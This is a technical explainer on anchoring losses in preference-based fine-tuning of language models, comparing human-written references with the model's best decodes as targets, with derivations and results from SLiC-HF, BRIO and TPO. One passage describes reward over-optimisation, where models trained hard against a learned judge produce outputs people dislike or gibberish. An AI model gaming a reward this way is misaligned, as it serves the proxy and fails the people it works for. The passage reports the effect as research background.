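# Anchoring preference-based fine-tuning: human-written references or the model's own best outputs

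## Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the need for an anchor

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of outputs for the same input, making the better output of each pair more probable than the worse one. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate outputs that people wrote. Most versions add a second term to the training objective, the anchoring loss, which limits how far the model drifts while its rankings improve. In one family of methods, the anchoring loss does this by keeping a particular text probable. Developers must choose that text, and the two obvious candidates are the output a person wrote for the input and the model's own best output.

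Much of the early work used a single task, summarising Reddit posts. Reddit users often end a long post with a short version marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) filtered about 3 million such posts down to 123,169, keeping only those whose author's summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first real date, a cycle ride to the beach with someone he met at a festival. His TL;DR, which serves as the human reference for the post, begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified". The summary is imperfect because it leaves out the cycling and doesn't explain what the three years have to do with a first date.

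### The probability of a whole text

A language model writes one token at a time. Given the post x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole summary y is the product of these, as Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, set out. People normally work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

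log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | y₁, x) + log P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) + …

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a text with probability 0.01 and log-probability of about −4.6. A 30-token summary in which every token has probability 0.5 has a probability of about one in a billion, so these figures are useful only for comparing texts. Comparisons still tend to favour short texts, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. In the data of Stiennon and colleagues, the longer of two summaries had the higher log-probability only 26.4% of the time.

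Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to maximise the total log-probability of the human references in the dataset. Practitioners usually describe this as minimising cross-entropy. At each position in the text, the cross-entropy between a target distribution over tokens and the model's distribution is −Σ p_target(s) log p_model(s), summed over every token s in the vocabulary. The target puts all its probability on the token the person wrote, so the sum reduces to minus the log-probability of that token. Adding these values over the whole summary gives minus the log-probability of the reference. This stage produces the supervised model.

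### What one reference leaves open

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) call this a one-point target in *BRIO*. A model would get a perfect score only by assigning zero probability to every summary except the reference, even good paraphrases. No real model does this, and the objective doesn't specify how to rank two summaries when neither is the reference. Zhao and colleagues point out that if each post came with many human summaries, their relative frequencies could provide a ranking, but most datasets have exactly one per input. Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence, moves a little of the target probability onto other tokens, but it spreads that probability evenly, so it doesn't provide a ranking either.

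Liu and colleagues used BART, a pre-trained model that many summarisation systems built on, to generate candidate summaries of news articles. For each article, they picked out the best and worst candidates and checked which one BART considered more probable. BART gave the better summary the higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The two candidates differed widely in quality, with the best averaging 53.99 on the quality metric and the worst 33.48.

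That metric was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human reference. ROUGE-1 (the version behind those two averages) counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. So "best" in this experiment means "most like the reference", which is a limitation. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) notes that such a metric cannot show when a summary is better than the reference. Such summaries exist, since human labellers in the Reddit study preferred the output of a fairly small preference-trained model to the human reference 61% of the time.

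The low figure doesn't seem to be an artefact of ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar check against human judgement on Reddit summaries. On pairs sampled from their supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, the model's log-probability agreed with a labeller's choice 54.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% for ROUGE and 70.8% for a second labeller. Agreement for the same model's log-probability rose to 61.9% on pairs from a smaller model and fell to 47.3% on pairs from a model that had already gone through preference training.

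Newer models show something similar. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, drew 32 answers per prompt from Qwen and Olmo models on benchmarks that included mathematics, code and medical questions. Across different prompts in one dataset, higher probability often went with correct answers. Among answers to the same prompt it mostly didn't, and the correlations were scattered evenly around zero on every benchmark except MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The comparison with summaries is loose because these questions have right or wrong answers, but preference training does have to rank answers to the same prompt correctly.

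### Sampling and beam search

A weak link between probability and quality matters because every method of generating text from a model relies on the model's probabilities. A decode is an output the model generates for a given input. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Developers usually favor the more probable tokens by setting a temperature T below 1, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together pass a threshold p.

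Beam search instead searches approximately for the most probable whole text, keeping a fixed number of the best partial texts at every step. Liu and colleagues found that widening the search from 4 beams to 100 lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score from 44.29 to 42.79. A wider search would have found better summaries if probability tracked quality.

### Preference pairs and judges

Preference training adds the ranking that supervised fine-tuning lacks. A labeller reads a post and two summaries and picks the better summary, which creates a preference pair. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 of these comparisons. Nobody can label every summary a model might produce during training, so developers train a judge model on the pairs to label the rest.

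One kind of judge is a reward model, which reads a single summary and returns a score r. Its training loss for a pair is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where y⁺ is the preferred summary, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13; if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. A ranking model, by contrast, reads both summaries and names a winner, and it can rank eight candidates through a knock-out tournament of seven comparisons. Zhao and colleagues built both kinds for the SLiC-HF work and found the ranking model slightly more accurate on held-out human preferences, at 73.23% against 71.34%. That is about as much as one can hope for when people themselves disagree this often.

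Developers can use a judge to rank several outputs the model generates for a post, then train the model with a ranking loss that makes the higher-ranked outputs more probable. The SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) papers call the resulting model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities follow the quality order of its outputs. This is unrelated to the other sense of calibration, in which a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

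### Why comparisons alone can spoil a model

A comparison constrains only the difference between two texts' log-probabilities. Suppose the better summary of the beach post has a log-probability of −40 and the worse one −38. Training can correct the order by raising the better summary to −36. It can also correct it while letting both fall, for example to −70 and −80. The model will then practically never write either summary, and the lost probability goes to texts that were never compared. Liu and colleagues report that a model trained on the ranking term alone could still score summaries but was no longer usable for writing them.

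The judge also causes problems because it only approximates human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models to optimise the same reward model increasingly hard. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, then worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran counter to human preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats this over-optimisation as unavoidable in principle whenever the reward is a learned model. As an extreme case, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shows story continuations from a model trained to maximise an artificial sentiment score without any constraint. The text is gibberish like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the average score was about +8.0.

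Training without an anchor does not always cause collapse. When Zhao and colleagues removed the anchoring loss from their 2022 method, the models still beat the supervised ones by 3.48% on average ROUGE, compared with 4.06% with a cross-entropy anchor. This was probably an easy test, because the method ranked candidates by their similarity to the human reference. Its ranking loss therefore already pushed the models towards human text and partly served as an anchor, which a loss based on a judge trained on human preferences does not do.

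### Measuring how far a model has moved

To say that a model has wandered off, one needs a distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q over outputs is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The value is zero when P and Q are identical, and it generally changes when they are swapped.

Imagine that only two summaries of the beach post were possible, one asking what to bring and one asking what to do. The supervised model gives each a probability of 0.5. After preference training the split is 0.99 to 0.01. With the trained model in first place,

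0.99 log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64 nats.

With the supervised model in first place,

0.5 log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61 nats.

If the trained model stopped producing the second summary altogether, the first figure would rise only to 0.69, while the second would go to infinity. KL with the trained model first, usually called reverse KL, therefore penalizes a model lightly for dropping things it used to write and heavily for starting to write things that the supervised model almost never wrote. Forward KL, with the supervised model first, does the opposite.

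The two directions of the divergence also give different values on real models. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) reports both for GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries, each estimated from 2,000 sampled texts of 64 tokens. The divergence was 0.12 nats with the original model first and 0.55 nats with the fine-tuned model first.

Lambert shows that the cross-entropy on a dataset equals the forward KL from the data to the model plus the entropy of the data. Training cannot change that entropy, so supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL, with the human data as its first argument.

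### Which text should the anchor make probable?

Put together, the objective for one input is

ranking loss − λ log P(target text | x),

where the anchor weight λ sets how much the second term counts. Zhao and colleagues posed the choice of target in 2023. It can be the human reference from the supervised dataset, which for the beach post means the young man's own TL;DR, faults and all. Or it can be the best decode, the winner among, say, eight summaries that the supervised model produced, in which case the target is only as good as the model's samples and the judge's taste. They found little difference between the two in their own experiment.

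A third common device avoids the choice. Stiennon and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the supervised model and subtracted a penalty from the judge's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( P_trained(y | x) / P_frozen(y | x) ).

The penalty, averaged over the trained model's own outputs, is β times the reverse KL. It uses no target text. A summary completely unlike the human reference incurs no penalty if the frozen copy gives it at least as much probability as the trained model does. The penalty requires keeping a second model in memory, which a cross-entropy anchor does not. According to Lambert, this penalty is the most popular form of restraint in reinforcement learning from human feedback as of 2026, so the question of which target text to use arises mainly for methods that use a cross-entropy term, alone or alongside the penalty. Many papers call the frozen copy the "reference model", which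 is easy to confuse with the human reference, a text.

The text developers choose can affect quality, diversity and drift. Quality is how good people, or a judge standing in for them, find the model's outputs. Diversity is how much the outputs differ when the model answers the same input repeatedly. Drift is how far the model's distribution over outputs has moved from the supervised model's, usually measured in nats of KL divergence.

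## How the ranking loss and the anchoring loss work together

For one input, the SLiC-HF objective of Zhao and colleagues is

L = max(0, δ − log P(y⁺ | x) + log P(y⁻ | x)) − λ log P(y_ref | x).

As before, y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and the rejected output, and y_ref is the anchor's target text. The first term, the ranking loss, is a hinge loss that stays positive until log P(y⁺) exceeds log P(y⁻) by a margin δ, and is zero from then on. In the Reddit experiments δ was 1, so the better summary had to become about 2.7 times as probable as the worse one. In the final runs of the 2022 SLiC work δ was 10, which requires a ratio of about 22,000. The anchoring loss, by contrast, reaches zero only when the model gives y_ref a probability of 1.

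### The gradient before and after the hinge reaches zero

Each training step moves the parameters a little way against the gradient of the loss. Write g⁺, g⁻ and g_ref for the gradients of the three log-probabilities. Each one is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of its text fastest. While the hinge is active,

∇L = −g⁺ + g⁻ − λ g_ref,

so a step moves the parameters towards y⁺, away from y⁻ and, with strength λ, towards the target text. Once the hinge reaches zero,

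∇L = −λ g_ref,

and the pair no longer matters. What remains for that input is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the target text, scaled by λ. If these steps happen to narrow the gap between y⁺ and y⁻ to less than δ, the ranking loss switches on again.

The hinge gives a weight of 1 to any pair short of the margin, whether it is just short or in badly wrong order, and a weight of 0 to any pair even slightly past it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a later and very widely used method, uses a smooth curve instead. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives that a pair's weight in DPO is proportional to σ(−m), where m is a margin measured relative to a frozen supervised model. That factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.05 at m = 3, and it never reaches zero. With the hinge, more pairs drop out as training goes on, so the anchor makes up a growing share of the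 total gradient even though λ stays the same.

### Only the difference counts

The ranking loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can reach zero while both fall. Whether the anchoring loss prevents this depends on its target. Suppose δ = 1 and training changes the log-probabilities of two summaries of a post from the "before" column of this table to the "after" column, while the log-probability of the human reference stays the same.

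| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| log P(y⁺) | −40 | −45 |
| log P(y⁻) | −39.5 | −46.5 |
| log P(human reference) | −50 | −50 |
| Ranking loss | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total with the human reference as target, λ = 1 | 51.5 | 50 |
| Total with y⁺ as target, λ = 1 | 41.5 | 45 |

The ranking loss falls from 1.5 to 0, its minimum, even though the preferred summary is now about 150 times less probable. When the anchoring target is the human reference, the anchoring loss is 50 in both columns, so the total loss falls by 1.5. When the target is y⁺, the anchoring loss rises by 5, which is more than the ranking loss falls, so the total loss rises.

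With y⁺ as the target, the total loss is 1.5 + 40λ before the move and 45λ after it, so the move lowers the total only when λ, the anchor's weight, is below 0.3. More generally, the ranking loss for this pair can't fall by more than its present value of 1.5, so the total rises if the target's log-probability drops by more than 1.5/λ nats. At λ = 1, this limit lets the target's probability fall to a little over a fifth of its current value. At λ = 0.01, the limit is 150 nats, which hardly constrains the model.

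The same bound holds for a human reference, but it protects a different text. At λ = 1, an anchor on the human reference blocks the move in the table only if the reference's log-probability falls by more than 1.5 nats. This could easily happen, since the reference is about the same post and probably shares some wording with the two summaries. Holding its log-probability fixed at −50 makes the protection look as indirect as possible.

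One SLiC-HF experiment suggests that the gap in protection matters in practice. Zhao and colleagues trained a model directly on the pairs that labellers had compared, most of which came from other models, with human references as the anchor. The ranking loss fell as expected, but the anchor did not stop the summaries from getting longer throughout training. Training on pairs of the model's own decodes converged without trouble, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar pairs, rather than the anchor, caused the growth.

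A best-decode anchor is also not always an anchor on y⁺. The SLiC-HF procedure runs a knock-out tournament among eight decodes, which yields seven pairs, one per match. The overall winner is y⁺ in three of them. In the other four, y⁺ is a different decode, and the best decode is a third text that affects the pair as indirectly as a human reference does. Later papers tend to simplify this. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe the SLiC-HF anchor as a term that raises the probability of the preferred output, and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) classes it as a "chosen-only term". Those descriptions fit only when the target is the best decode, and then for only three of the seven pairs.

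### Why both outputs can become less probable

The table compares two states of a model and doesn't explain how training would get from one to the other. While the hinge is active, every step moves the parameters in a direction meant to raise y⁺, so it may seem odd that y⁺ should fall. Yuan and colleagues explain it with a first-order approximation. They work it out for DPO, but with a hinge the algebra is the same and the constant in front is simply the learning rate η:

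change in log P(y⁺) ≈ η (‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻),

change in log P(y⁻) ≈ η (g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖²).

The inner product g⁺·g⁻ measures how much a step that raises the probability of one text also raises that of the other. When it is smaller than both squared gradient lengths, y⁺ becomes more likely and y⁻ less likely, as intended. When it lies between the two squared lengths, both probabilities fall if g⁻ is the longer gradient and rise if g⁺ is. The margin widens in every case, so the loss decreases even when y⁺ becomes less likely.

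Suppose a pair has ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5. If we leave out the factor η, a step changes log P(y⁺) by 4 − 5 = −1 and log P(y⁻) by 5 − 9 = −4. The margin grows by 3, but the preferred output becomes less likely.

Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected output often has the larger gradient. On the Reddit summaries, they found that both log-probabilities fell in some training runs and rose in others. The downward drift has since become a well-known problem with DPO. They also show, in a simplified setting, that the inner product grows with the number of tokens the two texts share, and two summaries of the same post decoded from the same model usually share many tokens.

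An anchor adds ηλ g⁺·g_ref to the change in y⁺ and ηλ g⁻·g_ref to the change in y⁻. If the target is y⁺ itself, the invented pair gives:

- change in log P(y⁺): −1 + 4λ
- change in log P(y⁻): −4 + 5λ

The preferred output stays level at λ = 0.25 and rises at any higher value. At λ = 1 it gains 3, but the rejected output gains 1 instead of losing 4, so the margin grows by 2 rather than 3. The anchor slows the margin's growth here because the two texts are so alike that raising one also raises the other.

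Now suppose the target is a human reference in quite different words, whose inner product with each of the two summaries is only 1. At λ = 1 the preferred output does not change, the rejected one loses 3, and the margin grows by the full 3. For a given λ, the reference protects y⁺ less and interferes less with the ranking. A reference closer in wording to the decodes would act more like an anchor on y⁺. These results follow from the approximation and made-up numbers, so they show only what the two kinds of target can do.

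### How strong the anchor needs to be

In BRIO, Liu and colleagues add γ times a ranking loss to the cross-entropy on the human reference, so a higher γ makes the anchor relatively weaker. To measure the effect of this balance, they trained BART with eight values of γ on CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles with bullet-point summaries.

| γ | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (BART unchanged) | 44.29 | 21.17 |
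| 0.1 | 45.08 | 21.63 |
| 1 | 46.01 | 22.22 |
| 2 | 46.36 | 22.79 |
| 5 | 46.91 | 23.03 |
| 10 | 47.22 | 23.31 |
| 100 | 47.78 | 23.55 |
| 1000 | 46.83 | 22.17 |

Quality rises steadily up to γ = 100 but has dropped by γ = 1000. ROUGE-1 falls to roughly its level at γ = 5, while ROUGE-2, which measures word pairs, falls below its level at γ = 1. A model that still picks the right words but has become worse at ordering them would produce this pattern. The pattern also fits Liu and colleagues' reason for keeping the cross-entropy term, which is that each next-token prediction has to be good and a ranking loss on whole texts does little to ensure that.

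The paper gives no scores for summaries written by the model trained on ranking alone, which could no longer produce usable ones. The reported ROUGE-1 of 47.28 comes from using that model to pick the best of the candidates written by another model, so it doesn't belong on the same curve as the other values.

Even at γ = 100, the ranking loss can override the anchor where the two conflict. In the CNN/DailyMail test set, 331 of the 11,490 human references contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links. BART had learnt the phrase and produced it in 96 of its summaries. The BRIO model never produced it, although its anchor was cross-entropy on references from the same dataset. Liu and colleagues think this is because candidates containing the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE, so the ranking loss lowered their probability.

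At the best setting, a γ of 100, the anchor is probably weaker than the ranking loss, but far less than a hundred times weaker, so this γ can't be treated as a λ of 0.01. BRIO divides each log-probability by the length of the text raised to a power, which is 2 on this dataset. For a 60-token summary that means dividing by 3,600, so a γ of 100 gives each pair a weight of about 0.03 on the ordinary log-probability scale. However, BRIO ranks 16 candidates at once, and the resulting 120 pairs per article add to the ranking loss's total weight.

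### Cross-entropy or token-level KL

In their 2022 work, Zhao and colleagues compared the cross-entropy anchor with one that also uses the human reference but measures distance from the supervised model. For the token at position t of the reference, let p_t be the probability that the current model gives it and q_t the probability that a frozen supervised model gives it. The two anchoring losses are then

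cross-entropy: −Σ log p_t

token-level KL: Σ p_t log( p_t / q_t ).

The KL formula, as printed, has only one term per position, for the token that the person wrote. Minimising it would be a strange way to anchor the model, because it would make the human's words less likely. If q_t is 0.5, for example, the term is 0 when p_t is also 0.5 and −0.17 when p_t falls to 0.25. The accompanying text describes a distance between the two models' distributions at each token, which needs a sum over the whole vocabulary, so they presumably computed that sum.

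With the full sum, the two anchors behave differently. If the supervised model gives 0.5 to each of two possible tokens, and the current model moves from 0.5 to 0.8 for the human's token, the cross-entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.22 and the KL rises from 0 to 0.19. Cross-entropy rewards any increase in the probability of the human's token, whereas KL penalises movement in either direction and has no gradient at the start of training, when the two models are identical. The KL term uses the human reference only as the text on which to compare the models. The penalty common in reinforcement learning instead compares them on text that the trained model has written.

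Zhao and colleagues tested the KL and cross-entropy anchors on PEGASUS, a 568-million-parameter model. They drew 15 candidates per input by beam search, ranked them by how closely the model's internal representations of them matched those of the human reference, and scored the results with a combined ROUGE measure on four summarisation datasets. The average gain over the supervised model was 4.09% with the KL anchor, 4.06% with the cross-entropy anchor and 3.48% with no anchor, which is about 85% of the gain with an anchor.

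That percentage is uncertain because two rows of the results table are suspicious. On RedditTIFU, a set of Reddit stories with summaries by their authors, the model without an anchor and the model with the KL anchor have the same three scores (30.73, 9.68 and 24.05), though their scores differ on the other three datasets. Two separate training runs are unlikely to agree to two decimal places on three measures, so one row may be a copy of the other. The published averages match the printed rows, so any mistake predates the averages.

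Excluding RedditTIFU, the gains are 2.42% without an anchor, 3.27% with cross-entropy and 3.12% with KL. The anchors then matter somewhat more, since training without one keeps only about three quarters of the gain. The order of cross-entropy and KL also flips, which is a good reason not to draw conclusions from the difference between them.

Training settings moved the results about as much as the anchor did. Three other runs in the same table have the same listed settings, although the fixed learning rate could vary between groups of runs. Their gains were 3.20%, 3.70% and 3.96%, a spread of 0.76 points, while an anchor added about 0.6. The three anchoring runs shared one learning rate, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but a model without an anchor might do best at a different rate from a model with one.

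The 2022 paper recommended the KL anchor. For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, which had performed about as well and takes less memory. The switch also made the choice of target text matter more, because a cross-entropy anchor makes the target text more probable, whereas a KL anchor keeps the model near the supervised model whichever text it is computed on.

### Why removing the anchor ruined one model and not the other

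The two results on unanchored training seem to contradict each other. SLiC and BRIO rank candidates in much the same way, by similarity to the human reference, which BRIO measures with ROUGE. The ranking criterion is therefore unlikely to fully explain the difference. Neither paper tests what else separates the two cases, so the explanations below are conjecture.

One possible explanation is the size of the margins. In BRIO, the required gap between two candidates grows with their distance in the ranking, by 0.001 per place on the length-adjusted scale. For two 60-token summaries, that is 3.6 nats per place, or 54 nats between the first and last of 16 candidates. SLiC's ranking loss uses the same margin for every pair, which was 10 in the final runs. A hinge loss gives no gradient once a pair reaches its margin, so a model trained with modest margins can stop changing before it has moved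 far, even without an anchoring loss. BRIO's margins would keep the ranking loss active for much longer. Training with BRIO's ranking loss alone at several margins, and scoring the summaries the model writes, would test this.

The models' purpose may also matter. Liu and colleagues wanted the unanchored model as a scorer, so if they kept the version that was best at picking summaries, they had no reason to stop training when its writing got worse. Zhao and colleagues judged every model by the summaries it wrote. Liu and colleagues also give no figures for their statement that the model "can no longer generate", so the real contrast could be smaller than it sounds. The only measured sign of worse generation in BRIO is the drop at γ = 1000, and that model still beat plain BART by 2.5 ROUGE-1 points.

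### Setting the learning rate and λ together

In the final runs of the 2022 work, Zhao and colleagues fixed the margin at 10 and required the learning rate multiplied by λ to equal 0.00001 (1e-5). Only the learning rate was then left to tune. The reason for the rule becomes clear from the update in the training algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, which is a plain gradient step:

new θ = θ − lr × ∇(ranking loss) − (lr × λ) × ∇(anchoring loss).

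Here θ stands for the model's parameters and lr for the learning rate. The product lr × λ is the step size of the anchoring term. Keeping it constant means that tuning the learning rate changes only the strength of the ranking loss. Without the rule, halving the learning rate would weaken both terms without changing their balance.

The best learning rate was 1e-5 on five of the eight datasets, which makes λ equal to 1. It was 3e-6 on a question-answering dataset, for a λ of about 3.3, and 1e-6 on a dataset of chat summaries and another of sentences written from structured data, for a λ of 10. The useful balance between ranking and anchoring therefore varied about tenfold between tasks, even with the same method and model. These runs used the KL anchor, so the values may not carry over to cross-entropy. The reasoning is also exact only for plain gradient steps. Many optimisers rescale the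 gradient, and with those the rule still sets the ratio of the two terms but not the absolute size of the anchor's step.

Zhao and colleagues report a learning rate of 1e-5 and a margin of 1 for SLiC-HF, but no value for λ. If they followed the earlier rule, λ was 1. At that value, an anchor on the preferred output would be more than strong enough to block the move in the worked example, while an anchor on a human reference whose likelihood did not change would allow it.

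## Anchoring to human-written references

### A pull that starts near zero

For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues ran preference training on posts from the same training set that they had used for supervised fine-tuning. An anchor on the human references therefore adds back, with weight λ, the loss that supervised fine-tuning had just reduced. A loss has zero gradient at its minimum, so the anchor would exert no pull on a perfectly fitted supervised model. The pull appears once the ranking loss moves the parameters away. For small moves it is roughly

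∇(anchoring loss) ≈ H (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the parameters of the supervised model and H for the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at that point. A spring obeys the same equation, with H as its stiffness. Here the stiffness depends on the direction. It is high for changes that quickly make the references less probable and close to zero for changes that hardly affect them, so the ranking loss can move the model a long way in those directions before the anchor resists.

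A toy model treats ten posts identically and decides only whether a summary opens with "I". Seven of the ten references do, so supervised fine-tuning brings the probability p of opening with "I" to 0.7. The average gradient of the anchoring loss with respect to the log-odds of p is p − 0.7, which is 0 at the start of preference-based fine-tuning, 0.1 at p = 0.8 and 0.29 at p = 0.99.

If the judge always prefers the summary that opens with "I", the ranking loss pushes the log-odds up with a constant force of 1 while the hinge is active. At λ = 1, the anchor's opposing pull never exceeds 0.3, so p rises until the pair reaches its margin, at about 0.73 for δ = 1 and 0.99995 for δ = 10. At λ = 10 and δ = 10, the two forces balance at p = 0.8. The anchor determines where the toy model stops only when λ is large enough for its pull to match the push from the ranking loss.

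### Why the starting pull is not exactly zero

The zero in the toy model is an average over ten posts. Each of the seven references that open with "I" pulls p up with a force of 0.3, and each of the other three pulls it down with a force of 0.7, so the forces cancel only when summed over all ten. A real dataset has one reference per input, so for the beach post the anchor makes the young man's own TL;DR more probable than it was under the supervised model. Zhao and colleagues trained on batches of 32 examples, which leaves some of this imbalance in every step.

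Developers also stop supervised fine-tuning before the training loss reaches its minimum. A real model can tell posts apart, and with enough training it would memorise their references. Zhao and colleagues kept the version with the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token) on held-out posts. The loss on the training references could still have fallen from there, so their anchor partly continues the supervised fine-tuning they had chosen to stop.

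Training past that stopping point may do little harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which learned from about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one pass through the data, but OpenAI trained its supervised models for 16 passes because the extra training improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings.

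### Control along the human's path

Each term of the anchoring loss conditions on the preceding words of the person's summary. For the beach post, the terms use the model's probability of "date" given "First", then of "after" given "First date", and so on. If the model instead begins its own summary with "A 20-year-old man", no term in this post's loss applies to the next word.

The model departs from the reference almost every time it writes. If each token of the reference has a probability of 0.5, only 3% of the model's samples still follow the reference after five tokens, and 0.1% after ten. *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) describes exposure bias, the mismatch between training, which conditions each word on correct human text, and generation, which conditions it on whatever the model has already produced, including its mistakes.

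The anchor still indirectly influences the model's own continuations, because the same parameters produce the next word after any prefix. A model that becomes incoherent after "A 20-year-old man" will probably get worse after "First date" too, and the anchoring loss will rise. More specific habits can change without raising that loss much. In SLiC-HF, the human references average 27 words and the supervised model's summaries average 24. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained on pairs labelled by the ranking model, with those references as the anchor, wrote summaries averaging 38 words. The anchor makes it probable that a summary ends after the last word of the human's text, but it doesn't determine where a different summary should end, so training on the ranking model's preferences could still lengthen the model's own summaries.

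The ranking loss does use text from the model, but in SLiC-HF the supervised model generated that text before preference training began. As training proceeds, the model's outputs move away from that text too. A KL penalty computed on fresh samples doesn't have this gap, which helps explain why reinforcement learning relies on it.

### A target the judge did not choose

When a judge picks both the preferred output and the anchor's target, its mistakes enter the objective twice. A judge that overrates long summaries will reward length in the ranking loss and may also select a long summary as the anchor. A human reference has faults too, but there is no particular reason to expect them to match the judge's. BRIO lacks this independence because its reference also decides the ranking, so a flaw in the reference affects both terms.

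Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Triple Preference Optimization*, tested something close to this. Their method, TPO, uses three answers to each prompt: a "gold" answer, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The loss is

−log σ( β log P(y⁺ | x) − β log P(y⁻ | x) ) − α log P(y_gold | x),

where β scales the comparison and α plays the part of λ. To simulate a bad judge, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs while leaving the gold answers alone. With every pair swapped, a model trained with DPO scored zero on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The TPO model got worse but remained usable. Saeidi and colleagues credit the gold term. The DPO model had also learned from the same gold answers, in a supervised stage beforehand, so earlier exposure to good text was evidently no protection once preference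 training began.

The gold answers in this experiment came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. The gold answer was the one with the highest score, not a human reference. The result therefore supports anchoring to a target that is free of the errors in the pairs, whoever wrote it. The test is also extreme, because a real judge is right more often than not and its errors tend to lean in a consistent direction, which random or total swapping doesn't imitate.

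Saeidi and colleagues also trained on 10,000 examples in which the gold and preferred answers had equal scores. GSM8K accuracy was 51.5, compared with 52.2 when training on properly ranked triples, and the Arena-Hard win rate was 8.2, compared with 6.7. An anchor's target therefore doesn't seem to need to be better than the preferred answer, which is mildly encouraging for human references of ordinary quality.

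TPO's large advantage on mathematics is harder to interpret. The UltraFeedback runs started from a pre-trained model with no supervised stage, so the gold term replaced supervised fine-tuning and there was no fine-tuned starting point to return to. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 51 and 53 whether training used 5,000 examples or 40,000, while the models that Saeidi and colleagues fine-tuned on the gold answers alone scored between 20 and 39. TPO's stable accuracy may mean that it preserved an ability the pre-trained model already had, and that the separate supervised stage damaged that ability.

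### Text outside the model's reach

A best decode has to come from the model's own samples. If the supervised model gives a certain kind of summary a probability of one in a thousand, a draw of eight will include one less than 1% of the time. A human reference can be that kind of summary however rarely the model produces it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot-control models, points out that supervised training in general raises the log-probability of the actions in the dataset, however improbable they were at the start.

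The pull is strongest on improbable text. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the cross-entropy gradient on that token's raw score has size 1 − p, so a token at 0.001 gets a pull of 0.999 and a token at 0.9 gets a pull of 0.1. This is useful when the person knew something the model hadn't learned. But it can also cause supervised training to overwrite things the model does well, and *Simple Recipe Works* mentions this effect when explaining why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting.

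*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines the tokens responsible, which it calls "Confident Conflict" tokens. At these tokens, the model is nearly certain of one word and the training text contains another. Text sampled from the model rarely includes them, because the model either gave each sampled word a high probability or was uncertain at that point. The paper proposes weighting each token's loss by the entropy of the model's prediction, −Σ p log p. A position with a 0.5/0.5 split between two words has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one with a 0.99/0.01 split has 0.06, so the second would count for far less. The drawback is that the model also gets less correction where it is confidently wrong.

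How much this matters for an anchor depends on whether the model has already trained on the texts. The supervised model has mostly learned what its references could easily teach it, so anchoring on them mainly preserves that learning. To teach the model something it would not write, developers would do better to anchor on human text left out of the supervised stage, but the pull is then large from the first step, and the spring analogy no longer holds.

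### When the reference is worse than the model's output

Zhao and colleagues note that people often collect reference summaries from web pages, where the quality and style may be poor. Lee and colleagues found a more specific problem with news datasets when they checked whether BRIO's summaries were faithful to the articles.

They used QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and tests whether the article gives the same answers, and G-Eval, in which a language model rates consistency with the article. BRIDO, their own method, changes how BRIO ranks candidates. It gives a high rank to a candidate that overlaps with the other candidates, on the theory that invented details vary from one candidate to the next while true ones recur. The reference can count as one more vote. On CNN/DailyMail they obtained these scores:

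| | QAFactEval (F1) | G-Eval consistency |
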